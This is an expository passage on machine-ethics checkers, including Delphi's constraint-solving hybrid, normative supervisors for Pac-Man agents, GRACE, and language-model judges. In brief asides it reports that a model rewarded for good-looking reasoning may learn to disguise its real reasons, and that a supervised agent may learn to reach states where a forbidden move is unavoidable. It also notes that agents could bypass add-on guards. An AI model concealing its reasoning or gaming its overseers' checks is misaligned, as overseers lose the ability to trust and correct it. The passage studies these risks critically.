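Despite these large gains in finding proofs, Quan and colleagues still call for human supervision of such systems in critical settings. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which describes a more recent method for translating arguments into logic, likewise presents the method as a research system, not a replacement for human-verified reasoning. For a moral argument, a person can probably help most by putting the formulas back into plain English and comparing them with the original, with particular attention to "all",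 "not", "if" and "unless".

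## Reconciling conflicting moral judgments

A theorem prover tests one argument at a time. Another kind of checker gathers many judgments about the same case, finds the ones that conflict, and works out which to give up. It can handle judgments that come without an argument.

The main example uses Delphi, a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and put it online, where the public sent it over four million queries. Their *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) describes a hybrid version that includes the checker.

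### What Delphi predicts

Delphi takes a short description from a user and returns a label (positive, neutral or negative) and a brief comment. It is built on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, mostly from educated white people in the US. It returns "wrong" for "killing a bear", "okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowd 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples, though both models are now old.

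This sensitivity to detail is useful, but it can also make a terrible act look better when the act has a pleasant-sounding purpose. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query that people find easy but Delphi can get wrong. The hybrid version is meant to catch such mistakes by comparing Delphi's answer with other judgments about the same event.

### From one query to many judgments

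For the query "shooting a bear to save your child", the hybrid works as follows:

1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". A filter keeps only those that entail the original and follow from it.
2. A parser splits the event at words like "because", "if" and "by". Here the parts are "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
3. Delphi labels the original event, each paraphrase and each part.
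4. A set of hand-written rules adds more labels.
5. The program links every pair of labels that violates a logical constraint.
6. A solver decides which labels to keep, and the majority label among those becomes the verdict.

The rules in step 4 come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the "common morality" that thoughtful people use implicitly in everyday decisions. Jiang and colleagues implemented ten principles based on his work, including prohibitions on killing, causing pain and deceiving. They chose Gert's theory as a demonstration and say that other rules would work too.

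The program can't apply a principle like "do not kill" directly to a sentence, because it first has to determine whether the event involves killing. It uses COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge, to guess what the person wanted, what they needed beforehand and what would happen next. It then counts morally relevant words in these guesses. One rule labels the event "neutral" if the counts point more strongly to protecting life than to killing, since saving a life may justify a killing. The rules are explicit, but they rely on facts from another learned model. A euphemism such as "clearing the village" would trigger the rule against killing only if COMET's guesses mentioned death.

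Step 5 uses three kinds of constraint. Identity constraints apply when two labels represent the same moral concept and so should match, for example when the program applies one rule to both the whole event and a part of it. Entailment constraints apply when one judgment implies another about a different concept, and contradiction constraints apply when two judgments are fundamentally in tension.

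### Maximum satisfiability

Deciding which labels to keep is a maximum-satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem. Solving an ordinary satisfiability problem means determining whether a set of statements can all be true together. When they can't, solving MAX-SAT means finding the true and false values that satisfy the most statements, or those with the greatest total weight. Designers can also add hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy.

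Here is a small example with invented weights. For "genocide for the greater good", suppose the system has three judgments:

- The original wording is acceptable (weight 0.6).
- A paraphrase is wrong (0.7).
- The rule against killing makes it wrong (0.9).

If a hard constraint requires all the judgments to agree, the verdict "wrong" means giving up the first judgment, for a penalty of 0.6, while "acceptable" means giving up the other two, for a penalty of 1.6. The solver chooses "wrong" because its penalty is lower.

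If we remove the rule and lower the paraphrase's weight to 0.5, the penalty for "wrong" is still 0.6, but the penalty for "acceptable" is only 0.5, so the solver labels genocide acceptable. The logic is the same in both cases, so the weights and the choice of judgments determine the answer.

With a single yes-or-no question like this, MAX-SAT is just a weighted vote, but it does more when the judgments concern different questions. Suppose a hospital's system holds three judgments, again with invented weights: doctors were right to treat one feverish patient who refused (0.8), they were right not to treat another who refused (0.6), and the two patients were equally confused (0.5). If a hard constraint requires the same verdict for equally confused patients, MAX-SAT rejects the judgment that they were equally confused, because it has the lowest weight. The result is consistent, but it would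 be a bad one if the medical records showed the same level of confusion. A designer could prevent this by making well-documented facts hard constraints.

### How the hybrid weights its labels

Jiang and colleagues' actual formula doesn't force the labels to agree. The solver maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the solver keeps label $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The second sum covers only conflicting pairs and adds 1 point for each conflict avoided, since $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one label of the pair. Keeping Delphi's label for the original event or a paraphrase is worth 3 points, and keeping its label for part of the event, or a label from a rule, is worth 1. The researchers chose weights that worked well on development data, so the weights don't measure confidence in any particular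 judgment.

If the first of the same three judgments, the approval of genocide, conflicts with each of the others, keeping all three gives a score of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Dropping the first gives only 6, from 3 + 1 for the remaining labels and 2 for the conflicts avoided, so the solver would not discard it. If the solver keeps all three, the majority vote is still "wrong" by two to one. But dropping only the rule also scores 7, and the vote would then be tied.

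The formula works better with more labels, because dropping a label worth 3 points improves the score once that label conflicts with more than three others that the solver keeps. In the published graph for "mass genocide for greater good", two paraphrases and six labels from rules are negative. Dropping an approving label that conflicted with all eight would lose 3 points but avoid 8 conflicts. The graph's final verdict is negative.

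However, those six labels come from only three principles, each of which the programmers implemented in two ways. A third implementation of "do not kill" would give that principle another vote, even though nobody had decided that killing mattered more. A principle's influence therefore depends on its number of implementations as well as its weight.

### A small gain on difficult cases

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, taken from the public demo, using the majority view of five annotators as the reference standard. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on these queries, but 2.0% lower on ordinary examples.

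Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the queries. If a test consists of cases that are difficult for one system, a system that makes different mistakes will tend to score higher on it, even if it is no better in general. If we treat both figures as percentage points, the hybrid is more accurate overall only when more than about 35% of queries resemble the difficult ones.

A designer might still prefer the hybrid, because approving of genocide is a much worse error than misjudging someone's table manners, but accuracy counts both errors equally. Unlike Delphi alone, the hybrid also lets people see in the graph which judgments conflicted and which ones the solver dropped, and change a rule they disagree with.

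### Testing Delphi for bias

To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This produced 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights and counted any disagreement as evidence of bias.

Delphi failed on 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105. The failures were concentrated in certain groups, with a rate of 6.07% for identities based on socioeconomic status, such as being poor or homeless, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

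The overall rate fell to 0.7% in Delphi+, which the researchers trained on additional judgments of 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This improvement came from better data, not from the solver or Gert's rules. Comparing Delphi's labels with each other would not reveal a bias that affected all of them.

Changing the wording made a larger difference. When the sentences stated that people "should have" each right, the original Delphi failed on only 0.2%. This suggests that many of the failures arose because the first wording can be read as a claim about the world, where poor people are often denied rights. The 1.3% may therefore include both prejudice and accurate description, and the test can't separate them.

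### The dispute over crowd judgments

The difference between describing and prescribing is also central to the main dispute about Delphi. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that crowd judgments are no basis for moral verdicts. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate, and we can check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such test, and the majority may be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues cite hostility towards Roma people, which most of the population shares in parts of Europe.

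Critics also object that averaging existing opinions leaves out the debate through which people come to reject practices like slavery. And nobody is clearly accountable for the verdicts. The crowdworkers made the original judgments, but they have no control over how a model uses them and may not know that it does.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the training data, and they say Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authority on how to live. They also see an advantage in starting from crowdsourced judgments, because researchers who write the rules themselves have to rely much more on their own values.

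Talat and colleagues reject the distinction because they think any system that outputs moral judgments is prescribing. Their earlier response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), gives an example. Delphi's output was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant, and some of its creators marked this as approximately correct, even though the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accepts moderate consumption. In doing so, they were endorsing advice as well as predicting what people would say.

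This is too strong as a general claim. A pollster can report that most people disapprove of something without telling anyone to stop doing it. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would call this wrong", and users can easily miss the difference. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website added a disclaimer within days of its release and soon afterwards required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

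The descriptive defence also depends on how people use the predictions. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a story generator towards more morally positive sentences. There, predictions of what people approve of determine what the program writes, so calling Delphi descriptive no longer answers the objection.

Gert's rules can overrule the crowd, so they might correct a majority's prejudices, but the experiment couldn't test this because its reference standard was also a majority vote. If a rule had corrected a prejudice that most of the annotators shared, the correction would have counted as an error. The 3.7% gain is evidence that the hybrid predicts crowd opinion better on difficult queries, but not that its verdicts are morally better.

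### Weighing reasons instead of votes

Another way to avoid following the majority is to give more weight to people who argue well. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's official verdict comes from the comment with the most upvotes.

In their system, GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records whether it attributes four things to the person who posted: harm, intent, empathy and an apology. It also scores the quality of the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on several scales. For harm and intent, the comment's weight is

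$$(\text{justification} + \text{deliberation}) \times \text{lack of bias}$$

so it can range from 2 to 50. A similar formula, based on ethical principles and fairness, applies to empathy and apology. A MAX-SAT solver called Z3 finds the values of the four factors that conflict least with the weighted comments. A fixed decision tree then converts them into a verdict. If there was no harm, the person is not at fault, and if the harm was intentional, they are. For accidental harm, the verdict depends on whether they showed empathy or apologised.

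Munir and colleagues present this as a search for logical consistency, but they add no hard constraints and nothing that links the four factors. The solver is therefore running four separate weighted votes. This can produce a verdict that most of the comments don't support, as in this invented example with three comments of equal weight:

| Comment | Was there harm? | Was it intentional? | Verdict from the decision tree |
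| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | No | Accident |
| Second | No | Yes | Not at fault |
| Third | Yes | Yes | At fault |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | At fault |

Harm and intent each win by two to one, so the system finds the person at fault, although only one comment supports that verdict.

On 600 contentious posts, the system changed Reddit's verdict in 372 cases (62%), usually from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues suggest that careful commenters notice what the poster left out of the story. The decision tree may also contribute to these changes, because it treats all intentional harm as blameworthy. If GPT-5.1 records harm whenever someone was hurt, a person who hurt a friend by telling a necessary truth would be judged at fault.

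Independent reviewers agreed with the system on 86% of 50 sampled posts. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers had fairly similar backgrounds. In a separate check of 400 comments, people found that GPT-5.1 had interpreted 81% correctly. The solver can't correct the other 19% because it doesn't receive the comments.

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the judgments of several language models without using logic. Each model rates how acceptable an action is from 0 to 1, and a statistical procedure gives more influence to the models it estimates to be more reliable. It estimates reliability from these same ratings, so a model with a correct but unusual view could lose influence. Yuan and colleagues put "coherence over correctness" because they think social dilemmas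 rarely have objectively correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues also found a case where their method didn't work. Four versions of the Llama model disagreed so much that training one of them towards the group's view made it agree with the group slightly less. They interpret this as a sign that there was no real consensus to learn. When there is no consensus, a checker should report the disagreement instead of releasing a verdict.

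## Checking actions before they are carried out

A robot in motion can't just report a disagreement and stop, as a system that only issues moral verdicts can, because standing still is also an action and may be the worst one available. Researchers have therefore built checkers that review an agent's decisions before they reach its motors or go out as messages.

### Governors and consequence engines

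The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early example, the "ethical governor", for armed military robots. When the robot's control system proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the shot only if no constraint forbids it and at least one obligation, such as an assigned mission, requires it. In one of Arkin's simulated missions, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because of the location.

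Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" relies more on prediction than on rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes two versions from the Bristol Robotics Lab. The first ran on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and evaluated every possible action on a simplified map. The second ran on humanoid Nao robots and evaluated only a sample of them. For each action, the engine simulates the robot's own movement and that of nearby people and robots, using simple assumptions about where they are heading. It then scores the result by how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how close the robot gets to its goal.

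In 2014, Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested the first version in an arena with a hole, using other robots as stand-ins for people. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the rescuer robot reliably drove into its path and made it turn away. When two headed for the hole at once, the rescuer sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither.

The engine re-evaluated its options about twice a second and kept no record of its previous choice. If the two rescues had similar scores, a small movement could change which scored higher, so the robot turned back and forth until it was too late to complete either. Each choice may well have been the best at that moment. Having the robot commit to a rescue once it has begun would fix this, but the engine would then need a way to evaluate a whole course of action, not just the next step.

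### What model checking proved

A model checker explores every state a program can reach and reports any in which a stated property fails. If it finds no such state, the property holds in every situation the model covers, which no number of robot trials could establish.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied this method to the first consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They wrote an executable model of the engine, replacing its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or the robot suffered it. They verified that the model followed the expected ethical principles. Dennis, Fisher and other colleagues used the same approach for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft turned left because continuing risked a collision with a manned aircraft and turning right risked hitting people.

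These proofs cover only the step from predicted outcomes to a choice, and they assume that the predictions are right. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge of the hole but the person keeps walking, the robot can choose exactly as the verified program should and the person will still fall in. The proofs also concern a model of the engine, not the software that ran on the original robots. Finally, someone has to choose the right property to prove, since even the robot that saved neither stand-in always selected the best-scoring action.

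The language for stating priorities was also coarse. It could express that outcomes for humans matter more than outcomes for robots, but not an exception, such as letting a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

Other researchers verify the rules themselves. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, convert a set of ethical rules into a network and search it for contradictions, circular dependencies, duplicates and rules whose conditions no other rule in the set can satisfy. This should catch many drafting errors, but a consistent set can still lack an important rule.

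### The normative supervisor

Arkin's and Winfield's designs predate the current interest in learned agents. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its designers may not know why it prefers one action to another. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues leave such an agent unchanged and add a module that checks its possible actions against written norms.

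These norms are defeasible, meaning an exception or a stronger norm can override them. The module's theorem prover, SPINdle, derives an obligation only if an applicable rule supports it and a stronger rule defeats any applicable rule against it. Designers can also write a "defeater", which blocks a prohibition without creating the opposite duty. For the feverish patient who refuses treatment, the norm could be "Do not treat a patient who refuses" and the defeater could be the patient's incompetence. The prohibition would then lapse instead of being outweighed.

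The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts, but after eating a "power pellet" can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids this. The agent has no action called "eating a ghost", only moving north, south, east or west and stopping, so the supervisor has to connect the two:

1. The agent sends its position, the ghosts' positions, whether they are "scared" (and so edible), and the moves available.
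2. The supervisor writes rules about what each move counts as. If a scared ghost is in or next to the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. SPINdle combines these rules with the norm and derives that moving north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the remaining move with the highest expected score.

The supervisor checks every possible proposal before the agent makes one. This is easy when the agent has only five possible moves, but would be impossible for all the sentences a language model could write.

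Sometimes every move is forbidden. The supervisor then takes each move in turn, supposes that it is obligatory, and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{number of rules applied} - \text{number of rules defeated}$$

The supervisor returns the move with the highest score as the "lesser evil". If several moves tie, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected game score, so a vegan Pac-Man trapped between two scared ghosts eats whichever ghost is expected to lead to a higher game score. The supervisor logs the violation.

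Counting violated norms is a crude way to compare wrongs. Suppose a care robot must either leave an injured person on the floor, which violates one norm, or enter a private room and make a loud noise, which violates two. If the designer has not ranked these norms, leaving the person on the floor counts as the lesser wrong.

The supervisor can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which produced contradictions in the standard deontic logic KD. The researchers added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When every move violated the vegan norm, the supervisor recommended only stopping. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor around a different reasoner, DLV, so the design does not depend on SPINdle.

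### Pac-Man under different norms

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) mainly tested an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts. They trained it on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 under each set of norms.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
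| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | About 790, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts until the first violation, then eat any | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |

The vegan norm reduced ghost-eating by more than 97% and had almost no effect on how many games the agent won. The researchers also proved that Pac-Man has no compliant move only when it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one approaching. Training can achieve a similar result. An earlier agent by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned the vegan norm from the start, ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, compared with 0.043 with the supervisor. The supervisor's advantage over training is that people can read the norms and change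 them without retraining the agent.

Stricter norms eliminated violations but sharply reduced wins. Pac-Man won only 13.9% of games when it had to avoid the power pellets, even though it doesn't need them to win. One reason is that it would let a ghost catch it rather than step on a power pellet. The other is that the agent's learned strategy didn't account for the norms. If the best move was through a forbidden cell, the supervisor removed that move, and the second-best was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand still indefinitely.

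In the last row of the table, Pac-Man was allowed to eat ghosts freely after one violation, and it violated the norm in 55 games. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the extra points to enter situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That would be a serious weakness, because the supervisor would be blocking forbidden moves while the agent learned to reach positions where every move was forbidden. But the difference between 55 violations and 43 is small and could be due to chance, so the experiment raises this possibility without confirming it.

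The logs from the first experiments also contained a violation that the supervisor could not recognise. Pac-Man and the blue ghost could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the supervisor allowed it, but the ghost then became scared and Pac-Man ate it. The researchers added a norm against entering a power pellet's cell when a ghost was near, and violations fell from one in 100 games to none. The later 1,000-game test had no violations even without this norm, so it gave little evidence that the norm had closed the gap.

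### How GRACE divides a decision

The supervisor's designers have to write all its norms in advance. Jahn and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for general-purpose AI, and designed GRACE so that people can correct the norms case by case. It splits each decision into three steps:

$$\Phi_{\text{perm}} = \text{MM}(o) \qquad a_{\text{prop}} = \text{DMM}(\Phi_{\text{perm}}, o) \qquad a = \text{Guard}(a_{\text{prop}}, \Phi_{\text{perm}}, o)$$

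The Moral Module (MM) receives an observation $o$ and derives the permitted types of action, $\Phi_{\text{perm}}$. The Decision-Making Module (DMM) contains the original agent, such as a language model, and proposes a concrete action $a_{\text{prop}}$. The Guard accepts or rejects this action. Only the Moral Module has to use explicit logic.

Action types are necessary because moral reasons rarely concern single operations. A therapist has a reason to protect a patient's privacy, but no reason as such to generate one word instead of another. GRACE therefore distinguishes a primitive action, such as dialling a number, from a macro action, which is a whole sequence of primitive actions and the states they lead to. An action type is a logical formula $\varphi$ that is true of some macro actions and false of others. "Report the risk of harm" is one such type. The Guard's test is

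$$a \models_s \varphi$$

which means that taking action $a$ in state $s$ falls under type $\varphi$.

The Moral Module derives the permitted types of action from a "reason theory", following the philosopher John Horty's work on default logic. The theory contains rules that link a kind of fact to a kind of action, and an order of priority among the rules. Unlike a strict rule, a reason can be overridden by a stronger one in a particular case and still count in the next.

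### From a patient's message to a phone call

Jahn and colleagues' imaginary therapy assistant starts with two rules:

- $\delta_1$: if data $X$ is private, protect $X$.
- $\delta_2$: if the patient expresses a wish $X$, follow it.

The second rule takes priority, so a patient can choose to have private information shared. Both rules are well formed, and I don't see anything in them that a search for contradictions or circular rules would catch.

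A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The Moral Module classifies the location as private, which triggers $\delta_1$. The message contains no explicit wish, so the only permitted type is "protect the location". Alerting the emergency services would disclose where the patient is, so the DMM proposes doing nothing. The Guard confirms that this discloses no private data, and the system takes no action.

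Every module has worked as designed. The correction has to come from the Moral Advisor, a person or other authority who reviews what the system did. The advisor's feedback names the action taken, the type of action that was expected, and the reason for it: the assistant did nothing, but should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module first checks which component was at fault. Reporting was not among the permitted types, so the fault was in the reason theory. The module adds a rule and gives it priority over every rule that the message had triggered:

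- $\delta_3$: if harm $X$ is foreseeable, report $X$, with $\delta_3 > \delta_1$.

In a second scenario, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Reporting the risk now takes priority over protecting the location, but there is no ranking between reporting and following the patient's wish, because the first case involved no wish. The Moral Module therefore permits both types of action, even though they are incompatible. In the example, the DMM chooses to report and proposes calling a number. The Guard then checks that the call would count as reporting.

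This ends well, but the reason theory did not ensure it. The Guard would also have approved doing nothing, since that follows the patient's wish. A few extra words in the message made inaction permissible again and left the most important moral choice to the DMM, which is supposed to handle practical goals. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because the DMM can estimate how real the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. That is sensible for close cases, but it brings back the opaque moral judgment GRACE was meant to avoid.

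In a position paper with colleagues, Vivek Nallur proposes resolving such conflicts by following the principle that the people affected have said they prefer. His example is a telepresence robot in elder care, whose camera gives a caregiver access to a patient but intrudes on the patient's privacy in the bedroom. Preferences could determine when the camera should be on. They help much less with the therapy patient, because that conflict is about whether to follow the patient's stated preference at all.

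The Moral Advisor could instead add a second correction that ranks $\delta_3$ above $\delta_2$. Learning from cases means people don't have to foresee every situation, but a priority added for one case applies wherever the two rules conflict. A patient who plans to drink heavily at a wedding, and asks the assistant not to tell anyone, has also made some harm foreseeable. The correction would then require a report unless someone narrowed the rule or added an exception.

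The Guard's test also needs revising, because Jahn and colleagues state that an action passes if it falls under *some* permitted type. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to talk about their family. The permitted types are protecting the address and avoiding the topic of family. A reply that avoids the topic but gives the address to a stranger falls under one of these types, so the test, read literally, would allow it. Requiring an action to satisfy every permitted type would fail in the second scenario, where the two types conflict. The Guard would have to use combinations of duties that the agent can fulfil together.

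### What exists so far

Jahn and colleagues use the therapy assistant as an illustration and report no tests of it. They cite two proof-of-concept programs that co-author Lisa Dargasz released in January 2026. One, rbama, applies the approach to reinforcement learning, and the other, guardiance, applies it to language models. They say these programs show that the approach is feasible. A full implementation is still in development, and the team plans to measure how much moral guidance slows the agent down, how reliably the agent follows the norms, and whether it can learn from real human overseers. They also plan to develop a precise language for action types and a way to generate the Guard's checks from them. The paper therefore leaves open how a Guard would decide whether a particular sentence protects a patient's data.

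More work supports the reinforcement-learning side. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents an earlier prototype, an agent that delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. The agent can knock people off the bridge, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent rescues them. At first, it has no rule that treats a drowning person as a reason to stop. When it passes someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" gives it that reason, and the agent adds a rule.

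The architecture uses a filter on the agent's actions to enforce the duty not to push people. A filter can't make the agent fulfil its duty to rescue people, so a separate network learns how to carry out rescues. This is an advance on a checker that can only block actions. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. However, the feedback came from a rule-based program, so the tests don't show how the agent would cope with people who disagree or change their minds.

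The quality of the feedback matters a great deal, because the architecture enforces whichever ranking the agent learns from it. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. She calls this reasoning "arguably" sound, but many people would call it wrong.

A Guard also protects nobody if the agent can bypass it. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) argue that safeguards added on top of a robot's operating system are quick to build but leave room for unforeseen unethical behaviour. They would put the ethical checks inside the operating system, where other modules can't tamper with them.

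### One act, many descriptions

All these systems depend on describing an action correctly, and any action has many descriptions. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. The assistant's phone call likewise reports a risk, discloses a location and goes against a patient's wish. The Moral Module can weigh these descriptions against each other only because someone wrote a rule for each. If the call also broke a promise the assistant had made, but no rule mentioned promises, the broken promise would not affect the decision.

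The Pac-Man experiments show how much the description can matter. Both cautious versions used the norm "do not enter danger". Pac-Man could still win some games when "danger" meant the power pellets' own cells, but could not win any when it meant the surrounding areas.

Broader moral concepts are even harder to define. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and applies it to the game by specifying that eating a person is not benevolent. This identifies only one way of failing in the duty, which is enough for Pac-Man. It would not be enough for a care robot, because the robot could satisfy the same definition while ignoring everyone it met.

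### Uncertain outcomes and mistaken observations

Some descriptions of an action become true only after it is carried out. Dialling a number counts as reporting a risk only if someone answers, but the Guard has to classify the action before the call. Jahn and colleagues accept that its test may have to be probabilistic, so someone must set a probability threshold. A low threshold seems right for an emergency call, since a failed call does little harm. The threshold should be much higher for giving the patient's location to a caller who claims to be their sister. The formula for the action type doesn't include these stakes.

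Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor avoids probabilities by treating any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as if it did. This works when a safe alternative usually exists. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that strict priorities can paralyse an agent when every option carries some risk. Suppose a delivery robot has a 2.0% chance of violating its most important norm if it does its job, and a 1.9% chance if it stays in a corner. Under a strict ranking it stays in the corner, however many lesser duties it neglects. Their alternative lets a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. Dargasz's rules have a related weakness, because they give rescue the same priority whether it is nearly certain to succeed or almost hopeless. She lists ignoring consequences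 and their probabilities as one of the problems with her approach.

Errors in perception are more basic because they change which norms apply. The Pac-Man supervisor receives exact positions from the game, and its designers acknowledge that in more complex settings its reasoning would depend on how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings. The 2026 system likewise assumes that every state comes with correct labels for the facts the norms mention. Its designers call this a strong assumption for many real-world problems and suggest that image recognition could supply the labels, but any recognition errors would then carry over into how the norms are applied.

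Using several sources can help. Bringsjord and colleagues design an "adjudicator" that receives conflicting reports from other agents, compares the arguments for them, and recommends an action with a justification. This only works if the reports differ, and in GRACE all three modules work from the same observation. If a patient hints at self-harm in slang that the system misreads as a joke, the Moral Module never triggers the rule about foreseeable harm, nothing prompts the DMM to propose a call, and the Guard approves a cheerful reply. If the Guard interpreted the message with its own, separately trained model, at least one module would be more likely to detect the hint.

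## Language models as judges of moral arguments

Provers, solvers and guards need a moral question in a form that a program can compute with, such as formulas, labels or types of action. Much moral reasoning doesn't come in that form. Suppose two doctors defend treating the feverish patient who refused. One says that the patient was too confused to decide. The other also explains why refusals normally matter, considers whether the fever might break in time to ask again, and describes what the staff should tell the patient afterwards. A prover could accept both arguments, but most people would find the second one better.

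A judge model can compare moral arguments because it takes ordinary text as input. It still needs a standard to judge by, and researchers have mainly used written principles, a competing argument or a rubric.

### Written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) popularized the use of written principles. In its first stage, a model answered a harmful request, then used a principle to critique and revise its answer. In the second stage, a judge model received a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, and gave the probability that each reply was better. Anthropic used these probabilities to train another model, which then scored replies during reinforcement learning.

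OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) used longer and more detailed standards. Its judge scored each answer to a request against the part of OpenAI's safety policy that covered that kind of request. OpenAI also gave the judge the reasoning behind each answer when selecting training examples, but hid it during reinforcement learning because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to disguise its real reasons.

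Laboratories still use written principles in this way. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

A judge applying a principle must still make much of the moral judgment itself. "Respect the patient's autonomy" could count against treating the feverish patient, because they refused, or in favour, because the refusal wasn't an autonomous decision. If the judge returns only a score, nobody can tell which reading it applied.

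### A complete scoring rule

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) publish a scoring rule in full in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained a model on safety, mathematics and moral dilemmas. For an open-ended dilemma, the judge receives the context, some ethical criteria from the dataset and the model's answer, and classifies the answer as satisfying the criteria (YES) or violating them (NO).

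The system doesn't use the word that the judge would write. It uses the probabilities of the two words, including variants such as "Yes", to calculate the log-odds:

$$L = \log \sum_{v \in V_{\text{pos}}} P(v) \;-\; \log \sum_{v \in V_{\text{neg}}} P(v)$$

Here $V_{\text{pos}}$ contains the variants of YES and $V_{\text{neg}}$ the variants of NO. The moral reward is then

$$r_{\text{moral}} = \begin{cases} +2.5 & \text{if } L \ge 1.0 \\ -1.0 & \text{if } L \le -0.5 \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

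With natural logarithms, $L = 1$ means that YES is about 2.7 times as likely as NO, or 73% against 27%. The lower threshold, $L = -0.5$, corresponds to 38% against 62%. The model also earns 1.25 points for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, and loses 1 point if it doesn't. For a correctly formatted answer, the rule works out as follows:

| Probability of YES | Log-odds | Moral reward | Total reward |
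| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.10 | +2.5 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 0.85 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 35% | −0.62 | −1.0 | 0.25 |

Raising the judge's probability from 70% to 75% adds 3 points, but raising it from 40% to 70% adds none. This makes sense if mid-range probabilities are mostly noise. In ethics, though, a mid-range probability may be the right response to a hard case, and the rule then scores a careful answer to a close dilemma much like a bad answer to an easy one.

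Formatting also has a surprisingly large effect on the score. An answer that violates the criteria but has the right tags earns 0.25 in total, compared with −1.5 for an answer that leaves the judge unsure and lacks a tag.

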